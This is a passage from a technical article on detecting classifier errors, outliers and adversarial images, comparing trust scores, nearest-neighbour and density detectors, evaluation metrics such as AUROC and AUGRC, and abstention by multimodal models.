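where v_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is the area π. In the example, the density of A is 2/(4π), or 0.159, at (0, 0). At the outlier it is one twenty-fifth of that, because the radius is five times as large. Since k, n and v_D are the same for every point in a class, the filter can skip this calculation and sort the points by radius.

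A kernel density estimate places a bump, usually a bell curve, on every training point and averages the heights of the bumps at x. It measures how much data lies within roughly a fixed distance of x, whereas the nearest-neighbour method measures the distance needed to include a fixed amount of data. The user therefore has to choose the bump width σ well. Suppose each bump has height e^(−distance²/σ²). If σ is 1, the average is 0.43 at (0, 0) and 0.25 at the outlier, so the estimate correctly ranks the outlier lowest. If σ is 0.1, the average is 0.25 at all four points of A, because the points are so far apart that the other bumps add almost nothing to each point's own, and the estimate can no longer identify the outlier.

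Far from the data, the nearest-neighbour density falls as a power of the distance, while the bell curves fall so fast that a computer soon rounds them to zero. This difference doesn't affect the trust score, which uses density only to decide which training points to keep and never estimates it at the new input.

### A neutral score for distant rubbish

For that reason, the trust score doesn't show whether an input is far from every class. Suppose the classifier assigns the point (1000, 1000) to B. The point is 1,406.4 from B and 1,413.5 from A, so its score is 1.005. The table compares this point with less extreme ones, using the filtered classes.

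| New input | Predicted class | Trust score | Distance to the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | A | 0.18 | 1 |
| (4, 5) | B | 5.66 | 1 |
| (8, 8) | B | 2.95 | 3.6 |
| (20, 20) | B | 1.34 | 20.5 |
| (1000, 1000) | B | 1.005 | 1,406 |

The score divides the distance from the input to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, which discards the size of both distances. Let R be the distance from the input to the nearest point of the predicted class, and G the distance from that point to the nearest other class. The distance from the input to the nearest other class can't exceed R + G, so the score can't exceed 1 + G/R, which approaches 1 as R grows. By a similar argument, the score can't fall much below 1 when R is large.

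Rubbish inputs far from the training data therefore get a neutral score, close to 1. A user who rejected every score below 1 would accept (1000, 1000). Requiring a score of at least 2 would exclude it, but it would look like a borderline case, and (8, 8) would still pass even though it is well outside both classes. Jiang and colleagues suggest using trust scores to notice when the inputs to a classifier have changed. That could work for a large batch, since the average score would drift towards 1, but a single score near 1 could come from either a strange input or an ambiguous one.

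### What the theory guarantees

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a high trust score means the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low score means it disagrees. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input.

The main condition is that, for some margin γ, if an input's distance to one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to another, the nearer class must be the more probable one. If γ is 0.2 and there is enough training data to ignore errors in estimating the high-density sets, the prediction must differ from the best classifier's when the score is below 0.8 and match it when the score is above 1.25. A score between 0.8 and 1.25 doesn't guarantee either result.

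The proof is short once we know that the estimated high-density sets are accurate. If each estimated set is within a distance e of the true one, each distance in the ratio is off by at most e. If the score is low enough to allow for this error, the true ratio is below 1 − γ. By the condition, some other class is then more probable than the predicted one, so the best classifier would not have made that prediction. The argument for high scores is the same, with the ratio inverted.

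A classifier can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of loan applicants with a certain profile repay and 40% default, and nothing in the data separates the two groups. The best classifier predicts "repay" for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that does the same can get a high trust score on all of these applicants. The guarantee identifies unreasonable predictions, as Jiang and colleagues stress, and misses errors that no classifier could have avoided. It is even less useful on static, where no digit is correct, so agreement with the best possible digit classifier is no reason to trust a prediction.

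The amount of data the method needs depends on the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. Pictures of a face that can only turn sideways and get brighter have thousands of pixels but two degrees of freedom. With n training points and d degrees of freedom, one part of the theorem's bound on the error shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)). Halving that part takes 16 times as much data if d is 2, and about a million times as much if d is 10. This rate depends on d rather than the number of pixels, even if some noisy points lie off the main pattern, but the filter must then discard a larger share of points than the share that is noise.

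### Tests on tables and images

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small tabular datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They ranked predictions by trust score and by the classifier's own confidence, then measured how accurate the highest-ranked predictions were and how many of the lowest-ranked ones were wrong. The trust score did better than the classifier's confidence in every comparison.

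The trust score also beat a ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction. That ratio is high whenever an input lies clearly within one class, even if the classifier chose another. The trust score would be low in that case, so its advantage seems to come from checking the prediction rather than measuring how ambiguous the input is.

As the researchers trained a neural network for longer on a small dataset of digits, the classifier improved and the trust score's advantage over confidence steadily shrank. The trust score remained better at every stage. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes that a comparison with neighbours can expose.

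On images there was little or no gain, even for CIFAR-100, where the network was right only 70.48% of the time and left plenty of errors to find. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". High accuracy might explain the lack of gain on the other image datasets, where the networks correctly classified 99.07% of MNIST digits, 95.45% of SVHN house numbers and 93.56% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

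They skipped the filter on these image collections to save time, and found that adding it didn't help. The theorem requires discarding more points than are noise, so it doesn't strictly cover the unfiltered version. The abstract's claim that the trust score consistently outperforms confidence therefore holds for their small tabular datasets, but not for the kind of inputs used in most research on fooling and adversarial images.

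### Choosing what to measure distance in

The distance between two inputs depends on how one represents them. If a table records income in dollars and age in years, a difference of $1,000 outweighs any possible difference in age, and the "nearest" person is the one with the most similar income. Rescaling the columns fixes this, but someone has to decide how much each should count.

Having many features causes a different problem: it can make all distances nearly equal. Suppose each feature of two inputs is drawn at random from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. With 10 features, the distance between the inputs is typically about 4.4, give or take 1. With 3,072 features, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is about 78, still give or take 1. The ratio of two such distances is then close to 1 whatever the classifier predicted. Real photographs are less random than this, but pixel distance also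 matches people's judgments of similarity poorly, as Smith and Gal (2018) emphasize in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

The obvious alternative is the embedding that the classifier itself computes. Jiang and colleagues tried the logits, the layer before them, and a version of that layer compressed to 20 numbers, and saw little difference. This is probably because these layers already reflect the classifier's decision. If a network mistakes a toad for a frog, its last layers have probably placed the toad among the training frogs, so its nearest neighbours will also be frogs and the check will miss the mistake. Likewise, an adversarial panda is close to its original in pixels but may be among the gibbons in the last layer.

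An embedding from a separate network avoids some of this circularity. Seldon's software guide *Trust Scores applied to MNIST* uses an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress images and reconstruct them. This one reduced each digit's 784 pixels to 64 numbers. The guide checks a simple classifier that is 88.6% accurate, using the distance to the fifth-nearest training digit in each class. The five lowest trust scores among the first 1,000 test digits all belonged to mistakes, and in each case the nearest other class was the right answer. Over two random splits of the data, the trust score usually ranked predictions better than confidence did.

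The classifier in this demonstration is weak for MNIST, which makes this a favourable case. The five highest trust scores were also all for the digit 1. People write 1s in much the same way, so a new 1 tends to be very close to one in the training data, which makes the denominator of the trust score small. With a single threshold for all ten digits, 1s would therefore pass more easily than digits that vary more.

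### Learning how much to rely on neighbours

The trust score uses a fixed formula and does not use the classifier's confidence. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents NeighborAgg, a method that learns how much weight to give the classifier's confidence and the nearby training data.

For a new input x, NeighborAgg finds the K nearest training points in every class. It converts the distance to the kth neighbour in class c, n_ck, into a similarity,

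s_ck = e^(−‖f(x) − f(n_ck)‖)

where f is the embedding, or the raw features for a table. With three classes and K = 3, this gives nine similarities, which form a list h. The classifier's three probabilities form another list, p. A small network then computes

t = softmax(Wᵀ g([W_h h, W_p p]))

Here g is a simple nonlinear function, and the method learns the weight matrices W, W_h and W_p from labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. The score is the entry of t for the predicted class. On Landsat, a dataset of satellite measurements, classes whose neighbours received a lot of weight tended to have little weight on the classifier's probability, with a correlation of −0.90. The method had apparently learned whether to rely more on the neighbours or on the classifier for each class.

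The comparison is also a second test of the trust score. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of confidence, the trust score and NeighborAgg, in that order, for separating right from wrong predictions.

| Classifier | Printed letters | Satellite measurements | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.853 / 0.958 / 0.991 | 0.881 / 0.916 / 0.934 | 0.652 / 0.616 / 0.676 |
| Random forest | 0.939 / 0.910 / 0.965 | 0.903 / 0.885 / 0.912 | 0.689 / 0.597 / 0.693 |
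| Neural network | 0.907 / 0.885 / 0.950 | 0.844 / 0.881 / 0.918 | 0.690 / 0.602 / 0.697 |

The trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine cases, a much weaker result than Jiang and colleagues reported. The datasets differ, and Xiong and colleagues describe the trust score without its filter. The lack of a filter may have hurt it on the credit-card data, where defaulters and non-defaulters seem hard to tell apart. NeighborAgg had the highest AUROC of the three methods in all nine cases, but it had the advantage of extra labelled data.

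On images, the trust score did better than in the original tests. Its AUROC was 0.96 on MNIST, against 0.90 for confidence, and 0.87 on CIFAR-10, against 0.84. On FashionMNIST both scored 0.91. The image networks were probably weaker than those of Jiang and colleagues. An almost uninformative ranking of the CIFAR-10 predictions had an average precision of 83%, which suggests that the classifier's accuracy was roughly 80%. If so, weaker classifiers gained more from a check against nearby training data in both studies. NeighborAgg added almost nothing to the trust score on these datasets.

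NeighborAgg can still be unreliable on rubbish inputs, even though its similarities depend on absolute distance. At (1000, 1000), every similarity would be about e^(−1,406), effectively zero. The list h then contributes nothing, and the score depends only on the classifier's probabilities, which can't be trusted there. The method could in principle learn that zero similarity to every class is a bad sign, but it trains on ordinary inputs, where this rarely happens.

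### Detectors that use absolute distance

A rubbish detector should measure how far the input is from any training data, regardless of the classifier's prediction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) embed the input with the classifier's last hidden layer, scale the embedding to length 1, and measure its distance to the kth-nearest training embedding. They used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The detector rejects the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, typically one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar inputs.

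In the worked example, such a detector would reject (1000, 1000) if it measured raw distances. It would accept (4, 5) whether the classifier predicted A or B, because it doesn't use the prediction. Absolute distance and the trust score therefore detect different problems.

An older detector by Lee and colleagues uses the Mahalanobis distance, which treats the embeddings of each class as a bell curve. Sun and colleagues found with a statistical test that the embeddings didn't have this shape. The table shows the share of foreign images that each method wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

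| Foreign images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% | 2.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% | 23.0% |
| Average of five collections | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% | 11.1% |

Contrastive training, in the last column, rewards a network for placing images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. It helped more than switching from Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours, so the embedding mattered at least as much as the distance rule. Even with contrastive training, the detector accepted 38.8% of the similar-looking photographs in CIFAR-100.

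Sun and colleagues also found it essential to scale the embeddings to length 1, but scaling discards some of the evidence that an input is far away. The points (5, 5) and (1000, 1000) both become (0.71, 0.71), so the detector would measure a distance of 0 between the second and a training point of class B. Similarly, in a ReLU network with no added constants, multiplying an image's pixel values by 10 multiplies its embedding by 10. Scaling removes that difference, so the detector gives both images the same score, although the network is more confident about the multiplied one.

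The method is still in use. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) adopts it as its test for outliers and calls the idea "elegant and simple".

Absolute distance is much less useful for catching ordinary mistakes. Xiong and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.76 on MNIST, 0.60 on FashionMNIST and 0.56 on CIFAR-10. The classifier's confidence had a much higher AUROC on all three. A photograph of a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog can still look like a typical photograph of an animal.

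### Nearly blank images close to a class

Smith and Gal describe fooling images as far from all training data by any reasonable measure, including perceptual distance. An absolute-distance detector can still accept some of them, because embeddings don't always measure similarity as people do. One example is the nearly blank images from SPOOK, white canvases with a few coloured dots. On DINOv3, Gupta and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.64 between such an image and the average embedding of its target class, compared with 0.61 for real photographs of the class. For embeddings of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × similarity), or 0.85 for the nearly blank images and 0.88 for the photographs. A detector that accepts a typical photograph based on its distance from the class average would therefore also accept a typical nearly blank image.

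The trust score would be no better. Jiang and colleagues allow a version that measures distance to the centre of each class. This version would give a score above 1 to every nearly blank image that was closer to its target class than to any other, if the classifier predicted that target class.

A detector that compares inputs with individual training photographs might catch more of these images, because a single photograph is harder to match than a caption. In a test with captioned photographs on OpenCLIP, the search succeeded for 87.6% of caption embeddings but only 41.2% of photograph embeddings. Gupta and colleagues didn't test a nearest-neighbour detector, and an attacker could search against one directly. They suggest checking whether several embedding models agree, which should help, since the images they generated rarely fooled a second model. An attacker who knows both models could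 try to fool them together.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used a true kernel density estimate to look for adversarial examples. If the network predicts class t for an input x, their score is

K(x, X_t) = Σ e^(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training points x_i of class t, and φ is the embedding in the last hidden layer. A low total means that the input is unlike the training examples of the class that the network chose. They expected an adversarial panda to leave the region of pandas and move towards the gibbons without quite reaching them.

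This score depends on both the prediction and the absolute distance. With σ = 1, the point (1000, 1000) gets a density of zero for either class, so the method would reject distant rubbish, which the trust score does not penalize for its distance. But the method does not filter out outliers. For (4, 5), the sum is 0.37 if the network predicts A and 0.52 if it predicts B, and nearly all of the 0.37 comes from A's outlier at (4, 4).

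Density also fails if the attack moves the input close to training examples of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second signal based on dropout, which switches off random units in the network. They ran each image through the network 50 times with different units off and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression then combined density and variation into one score.

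The table compares CIFAR-10 photographs altered by five attacks with the unaltered originals. It also shows how well the combined score separated the altered photographs from original and randomly noisy ones.

| Attack | Density fell | Variation rose | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 70.1% | 74.7% | 0.72 |
| Small steps until the answer changes | 76.4% | 83.4% | 0.81 |
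| Small steps continuing well past that point | 98.8% | 4.0% | 0.95 |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot | 91.5% | 93.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner, changing few pixels | 92.4% | 92.9% | 0.92 |

The third row shows why the two signals complement each other. An attack that continues well past the boundary makes the network's confidence in the wrong class very high, so the outputs hardly vary, but density still falls. A detector can't use the first two percentages directly because it doesn't have the original photograph, so the AUROC is the fairer measure. Over all five attacks, it was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

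Feinman and colleagues describe their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the two signals but not of the score that combines them, because they trained the logistic regression on adversarial examples from the same attacks it later had to detect.

### Neighbours in every layer

If an adversarial image is close to its true class in pixels and close to the wrong class in the last layer, its neighbours in the training data must change somewhere in between. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) check for this by looking up the image's neighbours in every layer.

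For each layer, their method finds the 75 training inputs whose embeddings are most similar to the new input's. For each candidate class j, it then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label. Call this number u(x, j). It is low if the training data support j at every stage of the calculation. To judge whether a given number is unusual, the method computes the same count for a separate set of labelled inputs, the calibration set, using their correct labels. The support for class j is

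p_j(x) = share of the calibration inputs whose count is at least u(x, j)

The method predicts the class with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility.

For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose 30 of them disagree with the label "7", and 600 of 750 calibration inputs have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours. The credibility of "7" is then 0.8. If the best label for a picture of static had 200 disagreeing neighbours, and only 15 calibration inputs had at least that many, its credibility would be 0.02.

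Credibility measures how unusual the disagreement is, not the chance that the prediction is right, so many correct predictions on ordinary inputs have a credibility of 0.3 or 0.5. Its advantage is that the user can choose what share of ordinary inputs to reject. Rejecting everything with a credibility below 0.05 should exclude at most about 5% of ordinary inputs, as long as they come from the same source as the calibration set.

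Replacing the network's own predictions with ones based on nearby training data barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The benefit was on unfamiliar inputs.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
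| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

These averages somewhat overstate the improvement. Credibility is also lower than confidence on many ordinary inputs, especially on SVHN, so a low average on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show how well credibility separates them from ordinary ones. An AUROC would have measured that separation.

On adversarial examples, the method recovered some of the correct answers. The next table shows accuracy before and after replacing the network's predictions.

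| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Many small steps | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and in this test the wrong class only had to score slightly higher than the correct one. Most of the neighbours in the earlier layers therefore still had the correct label. The attack with many small steps was harder to undo, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect that it gives the image some real characteristics of the wrong class. Most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the unprotected network was often more than 90% confident in its mistakes on the first two attacks. Attacks designed to evade such detectors later succeeded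 against nearly all of them, and the only partial exception Smith and Gal mention is Feinman and colleagues' dropout signal.

The neighbours can also help explain a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet network labelled "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class, judged by the last hidden layer, showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on grass, dressed in white like Obama. An earlier study had treated the "basketball" label as evidence of racial bias. The neighbours suggest that the ball mattered too, though they don't rule out bias. LIME might have highlighted the ball, but it couldn't have shown which training images made a ball in the air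 count as evidence of basketball.

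## How well the methods catch errors, rubbish and attacks

Researchers have mostly tested confidence, the trust score and distance detectors on different data with different measures, often in the paper that introduced the method. A fair comparison runs them all on the same predictions and treats each method as a score with a threshold. The system accepts the classifier's prediction if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a person.

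### Scoring a ranking

Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and, ranked from highest score to lowest, the third, eighth and tenth are wrong. The table shows coverage and selective risk as the threshold is lowered to accept one more prediction at a time.

| Coverage | Last prediction accepted | Mistakes accepted | Selective risk |
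|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | Wrong | 1 | 33.3% |
| 40% | Right | 1 | 25.0% |
| 50% | Right | 1 | 20.0% |
| 60% | Right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 70% | Right | 1 | 14.3% |
| 80% | Wrong | 2 | 25.0% |
| 90% | Right | 2 | 22.2% |
| 100% | Wrong | 3 | 30.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the first. A user who tolerates a risk of up to 15% could accept seven predictions, although accepting only three would give a higher risk. A perfect ranking would put the three mistakes last and keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 70%.

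Pairing each of the seven right predictions with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the right prediction has the higher score, here 15 of 21, or 0.71. It depends on how the scores rank the predictions, but not on how many are wrong. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) depends on both. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, here 0.187, and lower is better.

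The worse of two rankings can have the better AURC, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out. Suppose another score puts the same three mistakes in fifth, seventh and eighth place. It orders only 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, so the AUROC falls to 0.67, but the AURC improves to 0.166. A mistake near the top makes up a large share of the few predictions accepted at that point, so it dominates the average.

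Traub and colleagues instead count accepted mistakes, or silent failures, as a share of all predictions. The average of this share over all levels of coverage is the AUGRC. For a classifier with accuracy a, it equals

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

This gives 0.105 for the first ranking and 0.115 for the second, so the better ranking gets the better score. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores, replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of six image collections. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with the lower accuracy and the worse ranking got the better AURC because of a few confident mistakes out of 446. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled.

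An average over all thresholds is useful for comparing methods, but a user applies only one threshold. A clinic that will accept only the most confident 30% of predictions should look at the risk at 30% coverage.

### Errors, foreign inputs and attackers

A score can be excellent at detecting foreign inputs but no better than chance at detecting ordinary errors, which are wrong predictions on familiar inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 72 familiar inputs that it gets right, 8 familiar inputs that it gets wrong, and 20 foreign inputs that belong to none of its classes. The score ranks every foreign input below every familiar one but orders the familiar ones at random. Its AUROC is 1 for foreign inputs and 0.5 for ordinary errors. Pooling all 28 wrong predictions gives an AUROC of 0.86, which hides the score's failure to detect ordinary errors.

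Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that many researchers say they want to detect a classifier's failures but test whether their method detects outliers. The two goals can conflict. A detector that rejects a photograph of a cat in fog may get credit for finding an outlier, even when the classifier labelled the cat correctly and the user loses a correct answer. The same test rewards the detector for accepting a clear photograph of a cat that the classifier mislabelled.

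Attacks require a third test because attackers can adapt to the detector. An AUROC of 0.95 on a fixed set of adversarial examples measures performance on those examples, whose makers may not have known about the detector. The altered CLIP model, for example, mostly resisted the existing fooling image but not a new one made to fool it. Even if a detector catches 99% of altered images, an attacker who tries 500 variants, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who uses the detector's output to guide the search would usually need fewer attempts.

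### Plain confidence as the baseline

Before 2016, researchers had no standard way to compare methods for detecting errors and inputs unlike the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* proposed a simple score, the classifier's own confidence. The table shows how well this score separated right predictions from wrong ones, and familiar images from Gaussian noise.

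| Data | AUROC, errors | Mean confidence, errors | AUROC, noise | Mean confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.97 | 86% | 0.90 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 80% | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 66% | 0.88 | 77% |

The digit network was 91% confident about noise on average, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking inputs by confidence still worked. This is compatible with the high error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues found, because they counted any confidence above 0.5 on a rubbish input as an error. A threshold of 0.5 accepts most of the noise, while one close to 1 can reject much of it. But this noise was not selected to get high confidence, and a fooling image with 99.99% confidence would pass almost any threshold.

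Confidence also worked on text, but less well when the foreign inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting words from tweets and only 0.61 for words from blogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

Even when a system has a high AUROC, most of the predictions it flags can be correct. The MNIST network misclassified 169 of 10,000 test digits (1.69%). If a threshold flagged 90% of those mistakes and 8% of the right answers, a reviewer would receive about 152 mistakes and 786 right answers.

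### Comparisons under several kinds of shift

By 2022, researchers had proposed many alternatives to confidence but had seldom compared methods from different fields. Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from four fields on six image collections, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope slides of tissue. They used familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and new classes. Confidence was the best score or close to it on everything except new classes, and no published alternative beat it across the whole range.

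The next table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a transformer that classifies CIFAR-100 images. The values are AURCs as percentages, so lower is better.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 photographs | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, TinyImageNet photographs | 25.5% | 22.2% |
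| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance helped with two of the three collections of new classes and hurt everywhere else. Even with new classes the difference was small, partly because every prediction about a new class is wrong, however the predictions are ranked.

The winning baseline is slightly more complex than "simple" suggests, because it includes a version that averages the confidence over 50 runs with dropout. This averaging often helped the convolutional networks but could harm the transformer's results. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, it raised the transformer's AURC from 6.3% to 30.4%.

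Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had lowered the measured performance of confidence scores. If the largest logit exceeds the others by 20 for one input and by 30 for another, a 32-bit number stores both probabilities as exactly 1, so the two inputs can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Earlier studies that used 32-bit confidences from such networks may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of other scores. Temperature scaling also reduces the problem.

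The main correction since then is to the measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommended, the AURC. Traub's team, which included several of the same researchers, found that it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Correcting this changed the order of the leading methods on most datasets, so small differences in the 2022 results are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) found no published method that beat the confidence baseline across realistic problems, though averaging over dropout runs improved that baseline. Rejecting uncertain cases still left many silent failures in three of the study's four tasks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also describes confidence as a strong baseline that more elaborate scores rarely beat at detecting failures.

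### The trust score on the same predictions

The 2022 comparison did not include the trust score, but two others did. One of them, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), compared nine scores on six medical image collections. None consistently beat confidence. The trust score did well on some collections but much worse than confidence on microscope images of kidney cells and on chest X-rays. In those two, the network's embeddings of different classes overlapped more, so the nearest training images were a poorer guide to the right class.

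Averaging several networks made predictions more accurate, but Bernhardt and colleagues found that it didn't consistently improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that it did improve the ranking on CIFAR-100, so the benefit seems to depend on the data.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a larger test on ImageNet classifiers. Each AUROC in the table is an average over 77 altered or unusual versions of the test data.

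| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY, the new method | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On average, the trust score did nearly as well as confidence, but it matched or beat confidence in only 17 of 385 comparisons across five classifiers. At worst, it scored 0.13 below confidence. The distances that ignore the predicted class were much less reliable, and on ViT-B/16 they did no better than chance. Corruptions such as blur account for 75 of the 77 versions, so these averages mostly reflect results on damaged photographs.

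Shin and Kim suggest that training arranges a network's embeddings so that the last layer can separate the classes, and that a distance in the full embedding adds little to the confidence because it mostly measures the same separation. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then measures, in the remaining directions, the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, using only images that the classifier got right.

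CANARY then compares the new input with validation images that the classifier got right. Let s_m be the share of them with no higher confidence, and s_r the share with a greater distance. The combined score is

S = w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r)

Shin and Kim choose w on validation data. For example, with w = 0.7, an input with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.87, while one with s_m = 0.2 and s_r = 0.5 scores −1.33. The first has higher confidence but ranks lower because it is so unusual for its class.

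CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of confidence in 379 of the 385 comparisons, and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. Most gains were small, and the largest came where confidence ranked predictions worst. CANARY can't detect an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Many adversarial attacks aim to produce such inputs, but Shin and Kim leave adversarial attacks to future work.

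### Comparing an image with other images

A classifier built on CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* that this leaves out useful information, because two classes can be easier to tell apart by comparing images with each other. In their example, the gap in similarity between "dog" and "seaplane" was 0.13 when they compared an image with captions and 0.29 when they compared it with other images.

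TrustVLM averages the embeddings of 16 labelled photographs of each class to make a prototype. When CLIP predicts a class for a new image, TrustVLM scores the prediction by adding CLIP's confidence and the image's similarity to that class's prototype. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane with a confidence of 0.8, and the image has a similarity of 0.1 to the seaplane prototype, the score is 0.9. A correct "dog" prediction with a confidence of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 1.3, so the correct prediction now ranks higher.

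Dong and colleagues compared TrustVLM with confidence and five other scores computed from CLIP's outputs. Confidence was the best of these six scores on average. In the table, TrustVLM's prototypes come from DINOv2, a separate image network.

| Test data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, TrustVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.859 | 0.951 |
| Satellite photographs | 0.764 | 0.855 |
| Aircraft models | 0.726 | 0.756 |
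| Car models | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Average of ten specialized collections | 0.822 | 0.870 |
| Average of ImageNet and four variants | 0.811 | 0.832 |

The gain depends on how well the second network distinguishes the classes. For the specialized collections, a threshold that accepted 95% of right predictions still accepted 54% of wrong ones on average, down from 70%. Used alone, similarity to the prototype had an AUROC of only 0.772, so it supplements confidence rather than replacing it.

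TrustVLM also had labelled photographs that the confidence baseline did not use. The comparison doesn't include the trust score, which uses labelled data in a similar way, so it isn't clear how much TrustVLM's particular formula matters. But one photograph per class was enough to beat the baseline, and the benefit levelled off after about four.

Dong and colleagues also let the prototypes influence the choice of class. This raised average accuracy on the specialized collections from 63.6% to 76.3%, but lowered the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.843. The system made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to detect. Most users would probably still prefer this system, but someone who compared only AUROCs would choose the less accurate one.

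### Abstention in multimodal models

A model that answers in words can abstain without an external score. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They made some questions about images and documents unanswerable, for instance by masking the relevant part of an image or adding a contradiction. The table shows results on the science and engineering questions for two models that are no longer current. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions the model got right, then the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

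| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention allowed | 60.7% / 1.2% | 68.3% / 4.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% / 1.6% | 64.1% / 4.8% |
| Rating of its own confidence | 57.7% / 26.6% | 62.8% / 39.0% |
| Explicit penalties for wrong answers | 59.7% / 41.7% | 61.8% / 37.2% |
| Second agent checks the answer | 38.2% / 82.9% | 53.6% / 61.7% |

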